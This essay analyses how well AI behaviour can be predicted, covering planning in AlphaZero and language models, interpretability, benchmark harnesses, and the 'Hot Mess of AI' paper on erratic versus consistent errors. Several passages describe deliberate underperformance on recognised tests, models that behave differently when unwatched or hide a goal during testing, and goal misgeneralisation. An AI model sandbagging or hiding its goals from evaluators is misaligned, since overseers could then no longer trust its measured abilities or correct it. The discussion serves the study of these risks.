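| Before she looks | 50% | 30% |
| The sensor | 50% | 60% |
| The electronic coin | 50% | 0.1% |
| A list of ten turns that someone wrote without seeing the path | 0% or 100% | 0.1% |

If she finds the sensor, her forecast of the result doubles, but she still has no idea which way the machine will turn. The list, which she hadn't thought of, lets her predict every turn and shows her that the machine will almost certainly fail.

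The observer might learn other useful things by looking inside the machine. The sensor could be wired to seek out dead ends, in which case a good sensor would make the machine more likely to fail. It might see only as far as the next bend, so the machine would do badly on a path with longer dead ends. Or a second sensor might detect people on the hill and switch the machine to different behaviour when nobody is watching, which the observer could miss even after watching a thousand successful walks.

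### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A real planner's methods can be much harder to recognise than a sensor. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess ideas inside AlphaZero that were new to people, and then teach them to some of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position it considers, the network produces long lists of internal numbers. The researchers compared these numbers along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with those along continuations it had rejected. They looked for a set of weights, *v*, that satisfied

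*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

*z*⁺ₜ is the list of internal numbers at step *t* of the preferred continuation, *z*⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products. The total measures how strongly some idea is present. If AlphaZero keeps choosing continuations with a high total, the idea may be part of why it chooses them. Many sets of weights can satisfy the inequality, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

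Most of the ideas were useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating an idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the ideas. They then kept only the ideas they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

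Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles went together.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying | Puzzles solved afterwards |
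|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the puzzles also tested how well the grandmasters could predict a stronger planner. Together they matched 13 of 52 moves (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

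In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight, and retreated to that same square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. This apparent waste of time left Black's king just weak enough for a trade several moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players normally avoid that trade, and without the pawn's move White would be losing.

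The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Some puzzles in the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although players this good already do that. The puzzles weren't typical of AlphaZero's play, because the researchers had looked for ideas in positions where two strong versions of it disagreed. The scores therefore don't show how often a grandmaster would predict its moves in an ordinary game.

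Even so, looking inside AlphaZero seems to have helped. The researchers used what they found to choose which of its many positions to teach from, though they had trouble putting the ideas into words. The grandmasters then became better at anticipating the program in positions they hadn't seen, without running a copy, but they still missed more than half of its moves.

### Looking for plans inside language models

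Language models write one token at a time, but there is evidence that they can plan ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes earlier work on how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. Given a first line about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found that it was representing "rabbit" internally before it wrote any of that line. When they interfered with this representation, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

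Someone reading the model's internal numbers at the end of the first line could therefore have predicted how the second line would end without knowing the words leading up to it. The passenger on the way to the airport could make the same kind of prediction, but without looking inside the driver's head.

Hanna and Ameisen think a model should count as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes what it writes before it. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin," a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", but this doesn't count as planning because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

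Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The largest model usually got this right, while the smallest always chose "a". Switching off a model's internal representation of "accountant" made the model less likely to write "an". In cases where a model had failed, making the representation five times stronger made "an" much more likely. When writing couplets, the larger models often identified a rhyme early, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

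A model can also contain information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple programs called probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal numbers at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest model of each of the three families studied. To test whether a model used this information, they ran it on a second poem with a different rhyme, copied its internal numbers at the line break into the run on the first poem, and checked whether the first poem now rhymed with the second.

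In Gemma-3-27B, this worked up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval, 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never worked, because those models used the last word of the first line to produce the rhyme and made almost no use of the information at the line break. An inspector who found the rhyme at the line break and concluded that it was the model's plan would have been wrong about both Qwen and Llama.

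Chess networks present a similar problem. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a network that represents future moves internally and uses them, but its learned habits can override this look-ahead when it chooses a move. *Before the Choice* (November 2026) proposes that researchers should have to show separately that a model contains information about a possible future, that it worked out that future, and that doing so affected its choice.

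Inspection may also help forecast how likely a behaviour is. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) stopped models partway through their written reasoning and used their internal numbers to estimate the probability of particular later behaviours. The estimates were much better than always guessing the average. If the software still picks tokens by random draws, this sort of inspection can give only a probability, however well it works.

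### Two views of how much opacity matters

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that seeing inside AI systems would help with many problems. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that many of the risks people worry about are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". In his view, developers can't rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand the mechanisms that might produce it, and they can only find out which trick questions will get dangerous information out of a model by trying them. He says that asking a model whether it is deceptive is about as reliable as asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

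His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would probably detect a model's tendency to lie or seek power, along with its strengths and weaknesses. In an early trial, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools for looking inside the model.

Amodei admits that much work remains. Researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

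The scan Amodei describes wouldn't let us predict everything a model does. He compares training a model to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener decides roughly where the plant will grow but can't foresee its exact shape. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what the patient will say next.

Yudkowsky treats unreadable internals as one problem among several in his long 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. His research institute, MIRI, has since published a revised version. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* states in point 25 that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems. Points 28 to 30 cover a separate problem. When an AI is smarter than people in some field, they can't check its plans by working out the consequences, because it will consider options they wouldn't think of and its actions will affect a world they only partly understand.

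Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century. That person could examine every part and still not understand why cold air would come out, because the machine depends on physical laws he has never heard of. He couldn't learn those laws by studying the machine, because they are knowledge about the world outside it. This would be true even though the design is neither secret nor too large to follow.

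The list puts all these points under one heading about the difficulties of transparency, but they need different solutions. The differences are easier to see if we suppose that Amodei's scan works perfectly. Suppose an AI proposes a new way of running a country's power grid, and the scan shows that its goal really is to keep the lights on. The engineers still can't foresee everything its plan will do, but they can expect the lights to stay on, much as a passenger can expect to arrive when the driver is a friend who knows the city. If the scan shows that the AI's goal is to cause a blackout next winter, they can reject the plan without finding the step that would cause it.

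Without the scan, the engineers would have to judge the plan by its contents, and if the AI is much better than they are, they might miss the dangerous step. So unforeseeable options matter most when people can't tell what a system is aiming at. Amodei's remedy would help with Yudkowsky's second problem too, although it wouldn't make the options any easier to foresee. (It also wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that means well and makes a mistake.)

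All this depends on whether people would recognise an aim when they saw it. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be so alien that they wouldn't translate into human ones. Chess provides some evidence for this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. However, the grandmasters learned something from ideas chosen for being unlike those in human games, so people can learn at least some unfamiliar ideas.

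### Seventeen million lines

Yudkowsky also says that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. In mathematics, people can still do an important kind of checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

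The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Anyone can read any line of the proof, but a mathematician who had read the first million lines couldn't have written the next million. If she could have foreseen the whole argument, she could have proved the hypothesis herself. Mathematicians knew for more than a century and a half what the last line of a successful proof would have to be, but not how to reach it.

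Reading all of it would take one person 97 years, at a minute a line and eight hours a day. Creel had made this point about earlier computer-aided proofs, where checking the cases by hand could take longer than a lifetime. A version posted five days later has only 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone could read that version in about five months at the same pace, but might be convinced of every step and still be unable to say what the main idea was.

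People could be sure the proof was right without foreseeing it or even understanding it, because the hypothesis specifies exactly what has to be true and a proof's correctness doesn't depend on the rest of the world. The engineers with the new plan for the power grid have no such specification of everything the plan must and mustn't do. Even if they wrote one, they would need an accurate model of the weather, the equipment and several million customers to check whether the plan met it.

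## How does it differ from not knowing what the system can do?

When a stranger sits down to play at a chess club, the members can't predict the result because they don't know how strong she is. If they learn that she is the national champion, they become fairly sure she will win, though they still can't predict her first move. Suppose instead that she is equally likely to be 400 Elo points stronger or weaker than the club's best player. Her expected score against him is 0.91 if she is stronger and 0.09 if she is weaker, so the members have to forecast 0.5, as they would for two equal players. They should still expect a one-sided game, but they don't know who will win.

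If someone knows an AI's goal, believing that it plans far better than people lets her predict a narrower range of results, whereas believing that nobody knows how good it is means she has to allow for a wider range.

### A device that may be a planner or a coin

Imagine that the observer at the path with ten forks is watching a device that is equally likely to be a perfect planner or a coin. Its chance of getting through is

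½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1,024

or just over 50%. Her uncertainty about the result is therefore about one bit, far more than it would be if she knew which of the two the device was. She gives it a 50% chance of turning left at the first fork, as she would for a planner or a coin.

She can learn whether the device is a planner or a coin by watching it walk. A perfect planner always takes the branch that leads on, and a coin takes it half the time, so each time the device takes that branch, the odds that it is a planner double.

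| Forks passed | Odds that it is a planner | Probability that it is a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

One dead end would settle the question the other way, because a perfect planner never walks into one.

Now suppose the device gets through and the observer takes it to a new path, where she again can't tell which branches are dead ends. She now gives it a 99.9% chance of reaching the end, up from about 50%. But she still gives it a 50% chance of turning left at the first fork, and she still thinks each of the 1,024 routes is equally likely, so her uncertainty about the route is still ten bits. To predict the turns, she would need to know which branches are open, and she can't learn that from the device's success on another path.

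The 99.9% figure depends on how likely she thought a planner was before she saw the success. If perfect planners are rare, and she began with odds of 1 to 999, one success would raise the probability of a planner only to about 51%. The figure also depends on her having seen every attempt. A salesman who sent 1,024 coins down the path would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and he could then offer that coin to her as a planner.

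One success also does not distinguish a perfect planner from a nearly perfect one. The planner with 95% accuracy completes a path about 60% of the time, so it would complete six in a row about 5% of the time. A test that quickly identifies a planner choosing by coin flip may be too short to tell two good planners apart.

### One model, two scores

With real AI systems, testers don't know in advance how often a capable system would pass. ARC-AGI-3 is a standard test that puts an AI into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores it by how many actions it needs compared with people. When it came out in March 2026, every leading system scored below 1%. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

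In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, looked for the reasons for the models' failures. Most commonly, a model correctly saw what one action did, such as rotating an object, but misunderstood how the game worked. This suggested that the models couldn't yet do the task.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified another cause. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record of a game grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead. On the public games, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, although the model was the same.

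A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize now publishes scores both for its own standard harness and for one adapted to each company's models. The table includes the November scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
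| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about 20 points in one column and by less than three in the other. The results also depend on how much reasoning the testers allow. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model scored 17.5% on the standard harness at the low reasoning setting and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning off. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A tester who tried only the low setting on the standard harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%.

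ARC Prize defends both versions of the test. The standard harness lets models be compared on equal terms, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A business deciding whether to use a model should care more about the adapted score. Someone worried about misuse needs to know what the model could do with the best harness anyone will ever build for it, and nobody knows that when the model is released.

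A high score shows that a system can do a task under the test's conditions, unless it saw the answers beforehand or cheated, but a system that scores low may still be able to do the task.

Someone can know that a system gets perfect scores without knowing which moves it will make. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels it was compared on. Someone who knows this can expect it to finish another game of the same kind, probably in fewer moves than she would need, but she can't list its moves until she has worked out the game herself.

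### Failing on purpose

A system may also do worse on a test than it could. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will score badly on a test of what it knows about them, and a user who gets around the refusals may discover that it knows a lot. A capable planner might also fail deliberately, if it could recognise a test and would benefit from people thinking it was weak.

If a planner might fail on purpose, the observer learns less from a failure. Suppose a perfect planner deliberately takes a wrong turn on half its walks while someone is testing it. The device is still equally likely to be this planner or a coin, and it walks into a dead end. Without the deliberate failures, the observer could have ruled out the planner. But this planner fails 50% of the time and the coin fails 99.9% of the time, so the probability that the device is the planner falls only from 50% to about 33%.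 A success would still be strong evidence, raising the probability to 99.8%.

If the planner failed every test on purpose, an evaluator would learn nothing about its ability from the failures, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. She would need a test that the planner couldn't recognise, or a way to look inside it. A better planner may also be better at recognising tests, so the systems whose ability matters most could be the hardest to measure.

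### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

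The review separates finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means using the flaw to make the program do something its owner doesn't want. An attacker needs both skills. To measure skill at exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

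The sceptics had reasons for seeing no gap. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. On several other tests, both models scored near the maximum, so the results couldn't show which was better. Similarly, a path with ten forks can't easily separate a perfect planner from one that is right 95% of the time. Later, harder tests did show a difference.

The best models had nearly maxed out every public test of finding flaws, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations using the model were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits to pay for it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

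Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that people had already checked heavily, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. That seems right, but it also makes curl a poor test for comparing those tools with Mythos Preview. If they had left almost nothing to find, even a much better searcher would have found very little.

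The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Epoch AI notes that the model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Quinn reported in the trade press that the tests also couldn't show whether the model could break into well-defended systems. So the institute had good evidence that the model was better than its predecessors, but much weaker evidence about what it could do to a real company.

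### How much one skill tells you about another

Finding and exploiting flaws are closely related skills, but strong evidence about one still left the other in doubt. With people, we often infer one ability from another, and we would expect anyone who can prove a difficult new theorem to pick up a simple puzzle game. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, but its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. The harness explains only part of that low score. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

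Suppose the device that got through the ten-fork path had been following other walkers' footprints. On a path that nobody has walked, it would do no better than a coin. If the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the device depends on something the new path lacks, her forecast of success falls from 99.9% to about 70%. More successes on paths that others have walked won't raise that forecast, but looking inside the device might. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, similarly complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that without a clearer idea of what is "under the hood", he is less confident about both what the system can do and what it can't.

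In another post, *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses people who drew sweeping conclusions from the model's successes of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system can learn whatever a person can. TecStudio's article on the 100% score, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), reported that users were still complaining of failures in November.

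Still, skills do go together to some extent. Epoch AI's combined score would make little sense unless models that did well on one hacking test tended to do well on others. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's team thinks this year's AI proofs in mathematics draw on the same abilities as its games, including planning and exploration. If the team is right, a high score in the games is some evidence of ability in mathematics. But GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a forecaster could be badly wrong in predicting a model's game scores from its ability in mathematics.

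### Evidence that outsiders can't see

A test result can also go out of date quickly. A forecast of AI's November scores on ARC-AGI-3 based on its March scores would have been wrong by at least 70 percentage points. To forecast the ability of next year's systems, you need to know how fast AI is improving, and the companies that build these systems hold much of the best evidence.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the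 earlier rate.

One piece of evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's version had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The same scores could mean quite different rates of progress at Anthropic, depending on which explanation is right.

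The public can't examine most of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. Publishing everything would therefore have left some doubt, but others could have judged the evidence for themselves.

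In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers couldn't tell from this whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

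The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

Access to a company's staff doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of employees who used its models. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

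Even METR's range for the current speed-up leaves the date of any future ability very uncertain. Three years of progress at the old rate would take about two years and four months at 1.3 times that rate, 18 months at twice the rate, and one year at three times the rate. Not knowing which rate is right doesn't justify assuming the slowest one, or assuming that things will be fine.

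## Do today's AI systems fail erratically or consistently?

A system that scores 80% on a test may fail the same fifth of the questions every time, or a different fifth on each attempt. Someone who has watched it take the test once can predict which questions it will get wrong next time if its failures repeat, but otherwise only roughly how many. The pattern of failures may also help explain what is going wrong. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would tend to repeat the same failures, while one that kept losing track of what it was doing would fail differently each time.

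Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each kind of failure language models show. The title comes from a 2023 theory by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He suggested that as people, animals, machines and organisations become more intelligent, they behave less as if they had a single goal and more like a "hot mess".

### Splitting an error in two

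Suppose a man weighs 70 kilos. One set of bathroom scales always shows 72. Another shows 68 half the time and 72 the other half. Each reading is two kilos out, so both scales have an average squared error of 4. But the first is wrong in the same way every time, and the second is right on average. Statisticians separate these cases with the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average reading and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance between each reading and the average reading. The first scales' error is all bias, and the second's is all variance.

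Statisticians usually apply this to a machine-learning model by training it several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues kept each model as it was and asked it the same question many times. They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answers every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

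To apply this to a multiple-choice question, you can write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If the right answer is A, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks A in 60% of its runs and B in 40% has an average answer of (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The average is off by 0.4 in two places, so bias² is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the average squared error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the remaining 0.48 is variance.

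| How the model answers (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Each option 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |

The most accurate model in the table has the highest error-incoherence. A model that guesses at random has an error-incoherence of only 50%, because the average of its guesses is far from the right answer.

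The paper's main results use a different version, which scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The researchers also tried the squared version above and one that only marks answers right or wrong, and they found similar patterns with all three.

### What the researchers tested

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. These were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, when they did the work. For each question, they generally collected at least 30 answers, each with a different random seed.

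Two of the tests were multiple-choice exams, GPQA in science and MMLU in general knowledge. In a third, SWE-bench, the model had to fix a reported fault in a real program, and the researchers recorded which automatic checks the program then passed. They also asked models questions about their own safety, such as how they would feel about being disconnected. When a question had no right answer to compare the replies with, the team could measure how much the replies varied but not their bias. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently in nearly every run.

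The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers grouped the questions by reasoning length or number of actions, and found this pattern in every test.

Models think longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether length was only a sign of difficulty. They split each question's answers at the median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. The question's difficulty can't explain that, because both halves are answers to the same question.

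A model may ramble because it is already confused, so the link between unusually long reasoning and erratic errors doesn't show that the reasoning causes them. Raising the limit on how much a model could think improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The results on size were mixed. The team grouped MMLU questions by the length of the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning on them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy.

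### A toy planner going downhill

To look at planning more directly, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl. The bowl's surface has the formula

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

where *x* is the current position, *b* is the lowest point and *A* sets the bowl's shape. They made the bowl long and narrow, curving 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The original program always takes a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. A network saw many examples of positions and the steps that followed, written out as digits, and learned to write the next step. The researchers then let it walk on its own, using each step it predicted to work out its next position.

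The networks' errors became more incoherent as the walk went on. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep a long series of steps on course.

Today's AI systems resemble the traveller on the path with ten forks who chooses correctly 95% of the time at each fork. He has the right aim, but he often fails, and not always at the same fork.

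### Averaging the answers

Averaging several attempts should remove erratic errors and leave consistent ones. To test this, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias didn't change.

For the model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, this gives:

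| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 9% |

With a majority vote of 25 answers instead, this model will be right about 85% of the time. But a model that picks A 40% of the time and B 60% will be right only about 15% of the time, which is worse than answering once. Voting selects the model's most frequent answer, so it helps only if that answer is right.

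On the path with forks, the traveller who is right 95% of the time could consult two equally good companions and follow the majority at each fork. If their mistakes were independent, his chance of getting through would rise from 60% to 93%. If all three relied on the same faulty map, voting would not help. They would also have to vote before each step, and Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an AI acting in the world, because nobody can undo its actions and let it try again.

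### Is a rock coherent?

The paper and its accompanying blog post drew strong criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM objected that the researchers had given "incoherence" a technical meaning that has little to do with its everyday one. He imagines a model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶. It almost never makes a mistake, yet it counts as extremely incoherent because at least 99.9% of its error comes from variance. He adds that a rock would count as perfectly coherent, as would a broken model that gives the same answer to everything.

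He is right that the ratio doesn't measure how often a system fails. In the multiple-choice example, the model with 90% accuracy had the highest error-incoherence. The researchers say they are measuring the composition of errors, not their frequency. That is reasonable, but a reader who wants to know how dangerous a system is also needs the total error and some idea of how much harm each error does.

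The researchers had to test the effect of difficulty, because harder questions could have produced more consistent errors. Another reader thought the result was trivial. He argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so a larger share of the error must come from mistakes unless the models also pursue wrong goals more often. His argument treats every mistake as variance, but a model that has learned a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer in every run, and the formula counts that as bias. In the multiple-choice table, the model that always picks B makes the most mistakes and has no variance.

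The same example shows a weakness in the measure, though. Hägele and colleagues introduce bias as the mark of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, but a popular misconception isn't a goal. RobertM makes this point about the toy planner. The small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they weren't good enough to reach it, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Bias fell with size because larger networks were more capable, so the fall is little evidence of what a capable system will aim at.

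Variance also lumps different kinds of failure together. Suppose a client asks an AI to book a holiday in Paris, and it books Rome in one run and Lisbon in the next, arranging the flights, hotels and museum tickets perfectly each time. Its errors look erratic across runs, but within each run it competently pursued one wrong goal, which is what would worry the client. A commenter who defended the paper thought that a system like this would be unstable. To keep its goal over a long task, it would have to retain a lot of information about it, and if it lost that information it might pick a different goal the next day and get nowhere. That may be true of a goal that takes months, but the AI would only need to keep this one for the afternoon it takes to book a holiday.

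The same commenter made the best case for the paper's relevance. Some people fear that AI systems will become very good at achieving goals in general before anyone has reliably taught them which goals to pursue. Such a system could find the best way to reach its mistaken goal and would usually take it, so its failures should repeat. He cites a video game agent whose trainers wanted it to collect a coin. It learned to run right instead, and kept running right when they moved the coin. If capable systems turn out to fail erratically, that is at least some evidence against this fear.

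Critics doubted the paper for two reasons. First, a skilled planner sometimes varies its actions on purpose, as in matching pennies, where the best strategy is to mix heads and tails evenly. However well it played, it would score as incoherent on a measure that compared its choices from round to round. Second, a system that hid its goal would behave well during tests and add nothing to either kind of error until it stopped hiding, so RobertM thinks the paper in effect assumes that such systems don't exist.

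### From small models to superintelligence

RobertM objected most strongly to the conclusions about future AI. The researchers suggested that failures might look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The blog post's example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Part of their argument is theoretical. A language model moves from one state to the next, and of all the possible systems that do this, only a vanishingly small fraction work towards a fixed goal. They argue that we therefore shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM answered with a reply generated by Claude Opus 4.5, which was that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems. Developers train systems towards what they want rather than picking them at random, and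 they put a great deal of effort into making models that can stick to a long task. I think this is a sufficient answer to the point about rarity, though it doesn't show that the effort will succeed.

The experiments don't bridge the gap either. They compare models of up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions, and RobertM notes that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent as models got larger or stayed equally consistent. With Gemma 3, another family of open models, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

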